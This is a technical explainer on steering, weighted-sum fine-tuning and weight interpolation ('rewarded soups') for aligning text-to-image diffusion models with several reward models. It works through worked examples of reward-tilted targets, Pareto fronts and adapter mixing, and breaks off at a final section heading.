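# Combining several rewards in diffusion models: steering at sampling time or interpolating fine-tuned weights

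## How an image generator can be made to serve several rewards

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps. Developers train such a network on a very large collection of captioned images, and the resulting base model produces pictures that resemble that collection. Users usually want more specific qualities. The picture should match the prompt, look good, and perhaps contain legible text, and these goals can conflict. Researchers turn each goal into a reward model, a function that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number for one criterion.

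The difficulty is making one generator serve several rewards at once, in a balance the user chooses. Rewards can steer the generator while an image is forming, without changing the network's weights, or they can act earlier, through fine-tuning (further training of the base model). Fine-tuning can follow one fixed blend of the rewards, or it can produce a separate expert for each reward. The experts' weights can then be averaged into a single network. Some newer methods run several experts side by side and blend their predictions at every step, or train one network that takes the desired balance as an input. Most of these methods aim, some more explicitly than others, at the same probability distribution over images, which is easiest to understand after learning how sampling works.

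### Sampling as repeated denoising

Training starts by spoiling clean images. Take an image x₀, shrink its pixel values by a factor a_t and add Gaussian noise ε of size σ_t:

x_t = a_t·x₀ + σ_t·ε

For small t the image is nearly intact, and at the largest t almost nothing but noise remains. The network learns to undo the damage at every level. What it has to learn is the score, ∇log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the probability density of noisy images at level t. The score is a vector with one entry per pixel, and it points towards noisy images that are more probable. (The word is an unlucky one here, since this score has nothing to do with the number that a reward model gives an image.)

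Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves the identity that connects the score with denoising, known as Tweedie's formula. The average of all the clean images that could lie behind a given noisy one is

x̂₀(x_t) = (x_t + σ_t²·∇log p_t(x_t)) / a_t

This average is the denoised estimate, a guess at the finished picture. A network that predicts the score can therefore also be used to compute this estimate, and vice versa. Many recent generators use a variant called flow matching. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) uses models of this type, which mix image and noise as x_t = (1−t)·x₀ + t·ε and learn to predict the velocity ε − x₀. Subtracting t times the predicted velocity from x_t gives the denoised estimate.

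*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as then alternating between two operations. The sampler computes the denoised estimate from the current noisy image, then draws a slightly less noisy image centred between that estimate and the current image. The original procedure typically needs about a thousand rounds, though later solvers need far fewer. Early rounds settle the layout of the picture, and late rounds fill in detail.

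The denoised estimate is an average of pictures, so it is blurry. Suppose an image has a single pixel, which is black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability, and the noisy value is 0.5. With a_t = 1 and noise of size 1, the formula gives an estimate of 0.46, a grey that no image in the collection contains. With noise of size 0.25, it gives 1.00 to two decimals. Reward models are meant to judge finished pictures, but in the early rounds this blurry estimate is the closest thing available. Large generators also usually do the denoising on a compressed code, which a decoder has to turn into pixels before a reward model can judge it. For this reason, *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) defines the reward on the decoded image.

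### The distribution that the rewards define

Common reward models predict aesthetic ratings, human preference or agreement between text and image. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026), for example, uses an aesthetic predictor and PickScore, a model of human preference. With m reward models r₁, …, r_m, the user expresses preferences among the rewards through weights w₁, …, w_m, which are non-negative and sum to one. The combined reward is r_w(x) = Σ w_i r_i(x). The weights are hard to interpret unless the rewards share a scale. If one reward runs from 1 to 10 and another from 0 to 1, equal weights leave the second with almost no influence. Golan and colleagues warn that rewards with large values or large variance can dominate training.

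Pushing r_w as high as possible would be a mistake. Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement, and a generator under enough pressure drifts to images that earn high rewards while real quality, diversity or prompt fidelity falls. That failure is over-optimisation. The usual remedy, which Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, adopt, is to charge for departures from the base model. Writing p for the base model's distribution over images and q for the new one, the task is to choose the q that maximises

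E_q[r_w(x)] − α·KL(q‖p)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images x drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as q favours images that the base model rarely produces. The KL strength α is the penalty per unit of divergence.

The problem has an exact solution, the reward-tilted target:

p*(x) = p(x)·exp(Σ w_i r_i(x)/α) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lu's proof takes two lines. Inserting the formula for p* into the definition of KL and rearranging gives

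E_q[r_w] − α·KL(q‖p) = α·log Z − α·KL(q‖p*)

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is never positive because KL is never negative. The best choice is therefore q = p*. A large α keeps p* close to the base model, while a small α concentrates probability on the images with the highest combined reward, at the risk of over-optimisation and lost variety. Many papers multiply the reward by λ or β instead of dividing it by α, and that multiplier equals 1/α. In a text-to-image model, the prompt is both a condition on p and an argument of the reward, and *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) writes the target this way.

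Nobody can sample directly from p*, for two reasons given by Cheng and colleagues. Z is an integral over all possible images, and a diffusion model generates samples from p but provides no easy way to compute p(x) for a particular image. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* explains how gradient steering, particle sampling and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can all be understood as indirect ways to reach the same target.

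It is possible to write down exactly how the sampler would have to change. Lu shows that the score of the tilted distribution equals the base score plus a correction:

∇log p*_t(x_t) = ∇log p_t(x_t) + ∇log h_t(x_t), with h_t(x_t) = E[exp(r_w(x₀)/α) | x_t]

Here h_t averages the exponentiated reward over all the finished images that x_t could lead to. By Tweedie's formula, the same correction shifts the denoised estimate by (σ_t²/a_t)·∇log h_t, and *VaLoP* (2026), a method for steering with reward gradients, gives this shift in flow-matching notation. Computing the average in h_t is infeasible for a real generator, so a common approximation replaces log h_t with the expected reward divided by α. The two agree only when the tilt is weak, so the approximation is least reliable at the strong tilts users often want.

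### Multiplying potentials and mixing models

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

exp(Σ w_i r_i(x)/α) = exp(w₁r₁(x)/α) × … × exp(w_m r_m(x)/α)

Each factor is a potential, a number that multiplies an image's probability, so summing rewards is the same as multiplying potentials. Because the reward weights sum to one, p* is also a weighted geometric mean of the targets that each reward would define alone, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. An image with one very small factor gets little probability even if it scores well on the other rewards.

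A mixture has one expert for each reward and picks one at random for every request, with probabilities given by w. The resulting distribution is the arithmetic average of the single-reward targets, weighted by w, so an image can be likely even if only one target gives it high probability.

The target distribution for a combined reward can differ from a mixture of the targets for each reward. Suppose the base model produces three images, A, B and C, with equal probability, and their rewards are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.2, 1.2). Take w = (0.5, 0.5) and α = 0.5. The combined rewards are 1, 1 and 1.2. Dividing by α gives 2, 2 and 2.4, and the exponentials are 7.39, 7.39 and 11.02, so C's share is 11.02 out of 25.80, or about 43%. For the first reward alone, the exponentials are e⁴ = 54.60, e⁰ = 1 and e^2.4 = 11.02, which gives C about 17%. The second reward's target swaps the shares of A and B and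 also gives C 17%, so an equal mixture of the two targets does too.

| Image | Rewards | Target for the summed reward | Target for reward 1 alone | Target for reward 2 alone | Fifty-fifty mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 28.6% | 82.0% | 1.5% | 41.7% |
| B | (0, 2) | 28.6% | 1.5% | 82.0% | 41.7% |
| C | (1.2, 1.2) | 42.7% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |

A user who asked for equal weight on both criteria would get an image that favors one of them about five times in six from the mixture. The size of the difference between the two methods depends on the KL strength α. At α = 0.1, C has a probability of 79% under the summed reward and well under 0.1% under the mixture. At α = 5, the summed reward leaves C close to its initial probability of one third.

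The product rule is exact only for finished images. For a noisy image, h_t is an average over the finished images it could become, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. In the toy case, when x_t is pure noise and all three images are equally likely, h_t for the summed reward is 25.80/3 = 8.60. Averaging the two potentials separately gives 3.90 for each, and their product is 15.2. At intermediate noise levels the gap varies with x_t, so adding corrections computed separately for each reward does not give the exact correction. Any method that treats the rewards one by one during sampling has this error.

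### Comparing trade-offs

With several rewards there is seldom a single best model, so researchers compare sets of models. In the standard definitions, given by Golan and colleagues, one model dominates another if its average reward is at least as high on every criterion and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no feasible model dominates, so a model on the front cannot improve on one reward without getting worse on another. Interference is a loss on one reward that comes from optimising or adding another, and some of it is unavoidable for any model on the front.

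In an example with four models, the average rewards are P = (8, 2), Q = (5, 6), R = (2, 9) and S = (4, 5). Q dominates S, but P, Q and R do not dominate one another, so these three form the front. Hypervolume summarizes a front as one number, the area (or volume, with three or more rewards) of the region the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. From (0, 0), P covers a rectangle of 8 × 2 = 16, Q adds 5 × 4 = 20 above it, and R adds 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 42. S adds nothing because Q dominates it. P and R alone would give 30.

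Hypervolume depends on the reference point and the scale of each reward. Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (1, 1) reduces the example's hypervolume from 42 to 26 with no change in the models, and multiplying one reward by ten multiplies the area measured from (0, 0) by ten. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point above it, so lower is better. With an ideal point at (10, 10) and both axes starting at zero, the example scores 100 − 42 = 58. They also point out that the true front is unknown in real applications, since a better training algorithm or starting model could push it outwards. Experiments can only compare the fronts that different methods reach under the same training procedure.

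Choosing at random between two experts already gives a range of trade-offs. A system that answers each request with P or R, with equal probability, earns average rewards of (5, 5.5). Changing the odds moves the result along the straight line between the two experts' points, which is the straight-line baseline. This only requires storing both experts, so a method that combines them has to end up above the line to justify its extra effort. Also, for any result below the line, some odds of choosing between the experts give higher averages on both rewards, so that result cannot belong to the true front.

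This is a stricter test than being undominated. If a model T = (3, 7) is added to the set, none of P, Q and R dominates it, and it raises the hypervolume by 1. But choosing R with probability 5/6 and P otherwise gives an average of (3, 7.8), which matches T on the first reward and beats it on the second.

The coin toss is a fair baseline only if the comparison includes distance from the base model. In the toy case with images A, B and C, experts that hit their targets exactly have average rewards of (1.84, 0.23) and (0.23, 1.84), and a coin toss between them gives (1.03, 1.03). The target for the summed reward does slightly better, at (1.09, 1.09), and its lead grows at α = 0.1, where it gives (1.16, 1.16) against (1.00, 1.00). If the compromise image were poorer, at (0.8, 0.8), the coin toss would win at α = 0.5, averaging 0.98 on each reward against 0.95 for the summed target. The summed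 target would still be the better solution of the problem as posed, because it stays much closer to the base model (a KL of 0.02 against 0.18). A plot of rewards alone does not show that difference. Average rewards also do not show what each user receives, so the coin toss can match a good compromise on average while producing mostly one-sided pictures.

### Steering, weighted-sum training and averaged weights

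Steering keeps the base model's weights fixed and intervenes while the image forms. In the gradient-based version, the sampler computes the denoised estimate, passes it to every reward model, takes the weighted sum, and nudges the noisy image in the direction that raises that sum. This requires reward models with usable gradients, and, as Jeon and Kim stress, the gradient calculation has to run back through the entire generator at every step. The derivative-free version produces several candidates and either keeps the one with the highest reward at the end or, in particle resampling, drops low-reward candidates and copies high-reward ones along the way. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) also divides the field into gradient-based and derivative-free methods. Steering needs no training, so the user can change the reward weights from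 one image to the next. However, each image takes more computation, and according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), steering with an explicit reward remains open to reward hacking, or over-optimisation.

Weighted-sum fine-tuning moves the extra computation to training. The developer fixes w and α, lets the model generate images, scores them with r_w, and updates the network's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. Cheng and colleagues explain that the KL penalty on finished images is hard to evaluate, so the training objective instead sums the divergences between the new and old models at each denoising step, which gives an upper bound on that penalty. The resulting network runs as fast as the base model but offers only one trade-off, and every other set of reward weights needs a new run. Covering two rewards in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs, three rewards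 take 66, and four take 286. Rame and colleagues argue that a fine grid is necessary because a small shift in preference can change the best solution considerably, and that the approach therefore does not scale.

Weight interpolation needs only one fine-tuning run per reward. In the recipe of Rame and colleagues, every expert starts from the same pre-trained weights and trains on its own reward. The developer then averages the experts' weights into a single network, called a rewarded soup, with weights θ = Σ λ_i θ_i, where the coefficients λ_i are non-negative and sum to one. The coefficients can equal the user's reward weights, or the developer can try several settings on validation prompts and keep the best. Generating an image takes no more compute than with one expert, and a new trade-off needs only a new average. But a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, so the recipe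 relies on linear mode connectivity, the property that networks fine-tuned from a shared start can be averaged without performance falling below the corresponding average of their individual performances. There is no mathematical guarantee that the averaged network samples from p* or from the mixture of the experts' targets, so what it samples from has to be determined by experiment.

Fine-tuning often trains a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter and freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix W, the adapter is a product BA of two thin matrices, and the tuned layer uses W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the adapter has rank 8, the adapter has 16,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in W. A developer can keep one small file per reward beside a single copy of the base model, and can strengthen or weaken an adapter by multiplying BA by a constant. Averaging the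 weights of such experts means adding their scaled adapters to the base weights, W + Σ λ_i B_i A_i. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately gives a different network, because the product of the two averages contains cross terms such as B₁A₂ that neither expert has.

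## Interpolating the weights of separately tuned models

Rame and colleagues adapted rewarded soups from model soups, an earlier technique usually applied to make classifiers more accurate. A model soup averages the weights of several copies of a network, each fine-tuned on the same task with different training settings. In a rewarded soup, each copy trains on a different reward, and the developer chooses the averaging coefficients λ after training.

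With two rewards and mixing weights spaced 0.1 apart, two training runs and eleven rounds of scoring on validation prompts replace eleven training runs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how closely the averaged networks match those that the eleven runs would have produced.

### Two hypotheses

Write R_k(θ) for the average score on reward k of the images that a network with weights θ generates, and θ₁, …, θ_N for the experts. Rame and colleagues rest their method on two claims, which they call working hypotheses because they can support them only by experiment. One is linear mode connectivity:

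R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i), for every reward k and every choice of λ

The right-hand side is the straight-line baseline, so the claim is that averaging the weights never does worse on any reward than picking one of the experts at random. Earlier work defined the property for a single measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and Rame and colleagues extended it to several rewards at once.

The other claim is Pareto optimality. It concerns the whole set of soups,

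{Σ λ_i θ_i : λ_i ≥ 0, Σ λ_i = 1},

and holds if this set contains, for every combination of rewards on the Pareto front, a network that attains it. Were it true, a user with any reward weights w could find a λ whose soup maximises Σ w_i R_i. The proof is short. A network that maximises the weighted sum must lie on the front, because any network that dominated it would have a higher sum, and the set of soups contains a network with the same rewards.

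Pareto optimality is a much stronger claim than outperforming a random choice between the separately tuned models. An interpolated model can comfortably beat that baseline and still fall well short of a single network trained on both rewards.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces one that performs badly. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes a severe barrier, a region of weights with high loss, that often lies halfway between independently trained networks. Curved paths around the barrier exist. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) points out that the early studies that found them started their networks from different random weights. When its experiments instead started from common weights, the loss stayed low along the straight line between a network trained on several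 image-recognition tasks jointly and one trained on the same tasks in sequence.

The two known ways to get such a straight path, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, are to have the networks share the early part of their training or to reorder the neurons of one network until they match those of the other. Rame and colleagues consider the results of reordering only moderate so far and rely on shared training. Experts fine-tuned from one base model share all of its pre-training. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the most important factor behind successful merging, because fine-tuning from the same checkpoint leaves the networks close together.

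Distance matters for a reason that a Taylor expansion shows. Let f(x, θ) be the network's prediction for input x. Expanding each expert's prediction around the averaged weights gives

f(x, Σ λ_i θ_i) = Σ λ_i f(x, θ_i) + an error of order ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The first-order terms cancel because the experts' weighted deviations from their average add up to zero. So when the experts are close, the averaged network predicts roughly the average of their predictions. Rame and colleagues checked this on image captioning. Averaging the two experts' outputs did somewhat better than averaging their weights, but it took twice as much compute per caption.

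A diffusion model's score follows from the network's prediction, so a soup of nearby experts behaves roughly like a sampler that averages the experts' scores at every step. If each expert has reached the target for its own reward, this average is the base score plus Σ λ_i ∇log h_i, with one h for each reward. Setting λ = w gives the reward-by-reward correction, which is right for finished images but only approximate for noisy ones. A soup of lightly tuned experts should therefore produce more compromise images (image C in the toy case) than a coin toss would.

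None of this guarantees that interpolation will work for real networks. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) states as a theorem, credited to Neyshabur and colleagues, that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the same low-loss basin, and deduces linear mode connectivity from it. But the deduction assumes that the basin is approximately convex, which is most of what needed proving. Rame and colleagues more cautiously describe the property as an empirical finding without full theoretical backing. They tested whether longer training would move the experts too far apart to interpolate, and found that the soups still performed well after twice as many training steps in news summarisation and captioning. Other researchers have since merged the experts repeatedly during training instead of once at the end.

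### Where the best compromise lies

A simplified model shows when a soup can be optimal. Suppose each reward falls off quadratically around its own expert:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²

Here η_i is the curvature, which sets how quickly reward i drops as the weights move away from θ_i. Any smooth reward looks approximately quadratic near its peak, so the assumption is reasonable if all the networks involved are close together. To find the best network for reward weights w₁ and w₂, set the gradient of w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ to zero:

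w₁η₁(θ − θ₁) + w₂η₂(θ − θ₂) = 0

θ* = (w₁η₁θ₁ + w₂η₂θ₂) / (w₁η₁ + w₂η₂)

The solution is a weighted average of the two experts, with coefficients proportional to w_iη_i. The Pareto-optimal solutions are therefore exactly the points on the segment between them.

The best coefficients can differ from the reward weights. For example, with curvatures of 1 and 4, experts at distance 1 from each other, and equal reward weights, the best coefficient on the second expert is λ = 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8. Reward 1 is then 0.64 below its peak and reward 2 is 0.16 below, an average loss of 0.40. Setting λ = 0.5 to match the reward weights would lose 0.25 on reward 1 and 1.00 on reward 2, an average of 0.625. The network at λ = 0.5 is the best choice for reward weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

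Much of the mismatch can come from the scale of the rewards. Multiplying reward 2 by four quadruples its curvature without moving its expert. This is a good reason to choose λ by validation. In captioning, with two standard text-overlap metrics as the rewards, Rame and colleagues found that λ = w also came close to the optimum.

The picture changes when the rewards disagree about which directions matter. Give the network two weights, x and y, and put the experts at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Reward 1 has curvature 1 in x and 4 in y, and reward 2 has the reverse:

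R₁ = −(x² + 4y²)

R₂ = −(4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)

With equal reward weights, x and y can be optimized separately. The best x is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8 and the best y is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. But the segment between the experts contains only points with x = y, so no soup can reach (0.8, 0.2).

| Choice at equal reward weights | Network weights (x, y) | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the experts | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | −2.50 | −2.50 |
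| Soup with λ = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Best single network | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.80 | −0.80 |

The soup is twice as good as a coin toss between the experts, so linear mode connectivity holds, but another network dominates it. The same is true of every other soup strictly between these experts. A plot of only the experts, the straight line between them and the soups would make interpolation look successful, because it would omit the networks that dominate the soups.

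Rame and colleagues prove a limit on how bad this can get in the quadratic case. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction, and let Δ be what each reward loses when one expert replaces the other (taken here to be equal for both). The shortfall of the best soup is at most

Δ · w₁²w₂²(M − 1)² / (w₁w₂(M − 1)² + M)

In the example, M = 4 and Δ = 5, so the bound is 0.45. This equals the gap between −0.80 and −1.25, so the example is a worst case. At equal reward weights, the bound is zero for M = 1, about 3% of Δ for M = 2, 9% for M = 4 and 17% for M = 10, and it never exceeds 25%. The proof assumes that the two rewards curve along the same set of directions and that each expert sits at the peak of its reward. One remedy is to use a separate coefficient for each network weight (0.8 for x and 0.2 for y), but this requires estimating curvatures for a network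 with billions of weights, which Rame and colleagues regard as the main obstacle.

The KL penalty should bring the best λ closer to w. Near the base model, the penalty is roughly quadratic in the weights and the same for every expert, so it adds equal curvature to all the objectives. For example, adding 16 to curvatures of 1 and 4 makes them 17 and 20, which lowers their ratio from 4 to about 1.2. At equal reward weights, the best λ then moves from 0.8 to 0.54, close to the λ = w from the argument about scores. By this reasoning, soups should work best with a large KL strength α and lightly tuned experts, and get worse as the tuning becomes more aggressive.

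### The image experiment

Most of the experiments by Rame and colleagues concern text, but one uses a diffusion model. They had pre-trained the base model, which has 2.2 billion parameters, on 300 million captioned images from an internal collection. It performs about as well as Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, on standard measures of realism and prompt agreement. The two rewards are the aesthetic scorers ava, trained on human ratings of 250,000 photographs, and cafe, trained on 3,500 real-life and anime or manga images.

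The training was simple. The base model generated 10,000 images for captions from COCO, a public image collection. For each reward the researchers discarded the lower-scoring half and rescaled the remaining scores so that the worst surviving image counted for zero and the average was one. They then fine-tuned the model on the survivors with the ordinary denoising loss, multiplied for each image by its rescaled score:

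r(x₀) · ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, prompt) − ε‖²

Training changed only the cross-attention layers, which connect the picture to the prompt, and some bias and scaling terms, about 10% of the parameters in total. It ran for 4,000 steps, with no further rounds of generation. For evaluation, each network generated 1,000 images from held-out captions, and all networks used the same starting noise for a given caption.

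The soups' front curved above the straight line between the experts, as linear mode connectivity requires. It also lay above the front from fine-tuning on weighted sums of the two rewards with the same procedure. Rame and colleagues also measured the realism of the soups' images and their agreement with the prompts, and conclude that the images remained coherent.

Soups with a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 on the cafe expert score higher on ava than the ava expert does, which does not fit the quadratic picture. The ava expert must therefore have stopped short of the best ava score the base model could reach. Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging also smooths out random differences between training runs, and they give this as the reason soups sometimes beat weighted-sum training. If they are right, some of the soup's lead here has little to do with combining rewards. An average of two weighted-sum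 runs would have been a fairer comparison, since the soup also uses two runs.

Two aesthetic scorers give limited evidence about combining rewards in general. Both judge how good a picture looks, and fine-tuning on ava also raised the cafe score. The conflict was mostly in one direction, with the cafe expert scoring poorly on ava. The test did not pair looks with prompt fidelity or legible text, where improving one may well worsen the other. The tuning was also light, since each expert learned in a single pass from the better half of the base model's own outputs. This would keep the experts close to the base and to each other, where the theory most favors interpolating weights.

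In a harder test from the same paper, Rame and colleagues added a third reward, a detector that estimates how likely an image is to be safe for work. It conflicts with the aesthetic scorers because it flags low-quality images less often. With all three rewards, weighted-sum fine-tuning scored higher than the soup. The captioning results were similar. Soups did best against weighted-sum training when the two metrics were alike, and fell behind when one of them was METEOR, the metric least like the others. Adding a third network, trained on an equal blend of the two captioning rewards, improved the front, so the two-network soups had not been Pareto-optimal.

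Rame and colleagues expect opposed rewards to be difficult because training on them pushes the experts further apart, which may break linear mode connectivity, and tends to increase the curvature ratio M. They suggest first training one model on the weighted sum of all the rewards, then fine-tuning the experts from that model and averaging them. This saves less training, since it adds a run that depends on a fixed set of reward weights.

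The image experiment is good evidence that averaging the weights of a large diffusion model works for mild tuning on related rewards, but weak evidence that the averaged models are Pareto optimal. In some later tests, run by researchers proposing other methods, the averaged models performed badly.

### Scaling and mixing adapters

Two other 2023 papers, mainly about faster training methods, tried the same interpolation on LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion. Both methods train the adapter by backpropagating the reward's gradient from the finished image through the sampling steps. This is far more efficient than reinforcement learning but needs a differentiable reward.

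Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, began by scaling a single adapter. Multiplying it by a constant below one moved the tuned model smoothly back towards the base model. To test this as a way to reduce over-optimisation, they trained on HPSv2, a model of human preference, and used the score from PickScore, a different preference model, as a rough check of whether quality had really improved. Scaling the adapter worked better than stopping training early or adding a KL penalty. It also takes less compute than the penalty, which needs a separate training run for each strength.

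Clark and colleagues then combined an HPSv2 adapter with a PickScore adapter, giving each a multiplier of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The multipliers did not have to sum to one, so both adapters could be applied at full strength. The style of the images changed smoothly between the two, and the mixed results were more saturated and detailed than the base model's. They judged the mixes by eye, without reward scores. Both rewards are fine-tuned versions of the same vision-language model, and tuning on PickScore alone raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.287 (tuning on HPSv2 itself reached 0.354). Because the two rewards are so similar, combining them is about as easy a test of a soup as combining ava and cafe.

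Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, chose two rewards that conflict more. One was an aesthetic predictor and the other was compressibility, which favours images that make small JPEG files. Such images tend to have plain backgrounds and little fine detail. They trained one adapter for each reward and mixed the two in equal parts. The table shows their three measured results beside two calculated ones. The coin toss is the average of the two experts' scores. The quadratic forecast assumes that each expert sits at the peak of a quadratic reward, in which case the halfway point loses exactly a quarter of the gap between the experts on each reward, whatever the curvatures.

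| Model | Aesthetic score | Compressibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic expert | 7.13 | 5.57 |
| Compressibility expert | 5.32 | 8.32 |
| Coin toss (calculated) | 6.23 | 6.95 |
| Quadratic forecast (calculated) | 6.68 | 7.63 |
| Adapters mixed in equal parts | 6.61 | 7.92 |

The mix beats the coin toss on both rewards, by 0.38 and 0.97, and is fairly close to the quadratic forecast. It keeps 71% of the aesthetic expert's advantage and 85% of the compressibility expert's, compared with half of each for the coin toss. For two rewards that pull in different directions, this result supports linear mode connectivity better than the results for the aesthetic scorers do, although it comes from a single mix.

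Both papers write the mix as a weighted sum of the adapters' parameters. Applied literally with a weight of 0.5, this formula halves A and B separately, which leaves a quarter of the change BA instead of half. Anyone reusing these coefficients should check how their software applies them.

Prabhudesai and colleagues say that the equal mix achieved the highest overall reward, meaning the highest average of the two scores. They compare it only with the two experts, not with a model trained on both rewards at once, so we can't tell from their results whether (6.61, 7.92) is close to the best available compromise.

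## Fine-tuning one model on a weighted sum of rewards

In tests by Rame and colleagues, weighted-sum fine-tuning did better than soups when the rewards conflicted, but their image tests used only light tuning. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares experts, weighted sums and soups on a recent generator with four rewards, and proposes a joint training method.

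### Which reward a weighted sum favours

When the rewards are differentiable, the developer can train the network directly to reduce the loss

L(x) = C − Σ w_k R_k(x)

The constant C is the highest total reward that any image is expected to reach. Ba and colleagues use the reward backpropagation of Clark and colleagues and, to save memory, run the gradient through only the last two denoising steps. Reinforcement learning can optimize the weighted sum when the rewards have no usable gradients. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) uses a version called Flow-GRPO with an aesthetic scorer and a prompt-agreement scorer. Training rewards each image relative to the others generated for the same prompt, with a cap on each update and the usual KL penalty.

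In both versions, a reward with a large range affects the total more than its weight suggests. Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP and ICT, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, and on HPS and HP, which predict human preference. Among images generated from one prompt during training, the standard deviations of these rewards were 0.09 for ICT, 0.03 for CLIP, 0.007 for HPS and 0.0006 for HP. With equal weights, a typical difference in HP therefore shifts the total less than a tenth as much as a typical difference in HPS.

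How easily a reward can be raised matters too. ICT varies most, but the expert trained on ICT alone beat the base model's ICT score on only 57% of images, compared with 88% for the HPS expert on HPS and 90% for the HP expert on HP. A model trained on all four rewards with equal weights beat the base model on HPS for 83% of images, but on HP for only 52%, ICT for 51% and CLIP for 47%. HP was as easy to raise as HPS when trained alone, but its tiny scale gave it almost no influence on the sum. Giving ICT and HP four times the weight of the other two raised HP's win rate only to 57% and still left HPS at 80%.

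The rewards interfered with each other on CLIP, since the CLIP expert beat the base model on that score for 53% of images, while every model trained on a weighted sum did so for fewer than 50%. Training on one reward can also lower others. After 400 steps on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. According to *POCA*, a 2026 method for text rendering, reinforcement learning on weighted sums is often unstable for this task, and the weights are hard to balance.

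### Why scores rise while images get worse

Ba and colleagues give two causes for reward hacking, their term for over-optimisation. One is that the highest score an acceptable image can get depends on the prompt. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the best ICT score varied widely between prompts. A single target C is therefore too high for some prompts, and training pushes their images past that limit, which is possible only by exploiting the reward model's flaws.

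This argument is not quite right, because C disappears when the loss is differentiated and its value therefore cannot affect training. The problem is that a linear loss keeps pushing the reward up, however good the image already is. A target for each prompt helps only if the gradient of the loss falls to zero when the image reaches the target, as it does with a squared error.

The other cause is weak reward models. On two sets of human preference judgements, CLIP picked the preferred image 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. Ba and colleagues class CLIP and HPS as weak and expect a generator to find shortcuts in them sooner. *Strong Reward Only*, which describes the same method under another title, concludes that adding rewards does not by itself prevent reward hacking. The ranking is not entirely independent, because Ba and several of the same colleagues had built ICT,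 HP and Pick-High, one of the two test sets.

### Pulling dominated images towards the front

Their method replaces the weighted sum with a target made of images that the generator can already generate. Before training, the model generates 50 images for each prompt, and all four reward models score them. The score vectors that no other dominates form that prompt's Pareto front. This preparation takes two hours, about 12% of the training time.

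During training, the model generates new images for the prompt, and the program selects those that the front dominates. Ba and colleagues define this as every point on the front dominating the image, so an image that beats even one front point on a single reward is not selected. The selected images then have to move towards the front, and optimal transport determines where each one goes.

Optimal transport finds the plan for moving mass from one set of points to another that minimizes the total distance moved, measured here as squared distance in reward space. Take two rewards, a front with points (5, 7) and (7, 5), and two dominated images at (2, 4) and (4, 2). The squared distance from the first image to (5, 7) is 3² + 3² = 18, and to (7, 5) it is 5² + 1² = 26. By symmetry, the second image is 18 from (7, 5) and 26 from (5, 7). The best plan therefore pairs each image with the front point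 that has a similar balance of rewards, for an average of 18 instead of 26. The real algorithm adds a term that lets each image split its mass among several front points, which makes the plan fast to compute.

The transport cost is the training loss, and its gradient flows back through the reward models into the generator. Whereas a weighted sum would push both images in the same direction with the same force, the transport loss pulls each one towards its own target and weakens as the gap closes. A reward with a wide range still dominates the squared distance, as it would a weighted sum, unless the developer rescales it.

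Every 100 steps, GPT-4o, a model that can analyse pictures, compares the latest images with examples of the flaws each reward model tends to cause. For example, HPS tends to produce over-saturated colours and vertical stripes, and CLIP pixelated textures. If GPT-4o detects these flaws, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the reported run, it dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. On 200 images labelled by experts, GPT-4o's judgements matched theirs 90.5% of the time.

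At step 800, once only ICT and HP remained and training had stabilised, the program stopped using the stored fronts. From then on, it pooled the images that all the processors generated for a prompt and gave each image its own target, the set of pooled images that dominated it. Each target was matched to a single source image, so only one transport plan was possible, and this stage pulled each image towards the average score of the images that dominated it.

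### Experts, sums and soups compared

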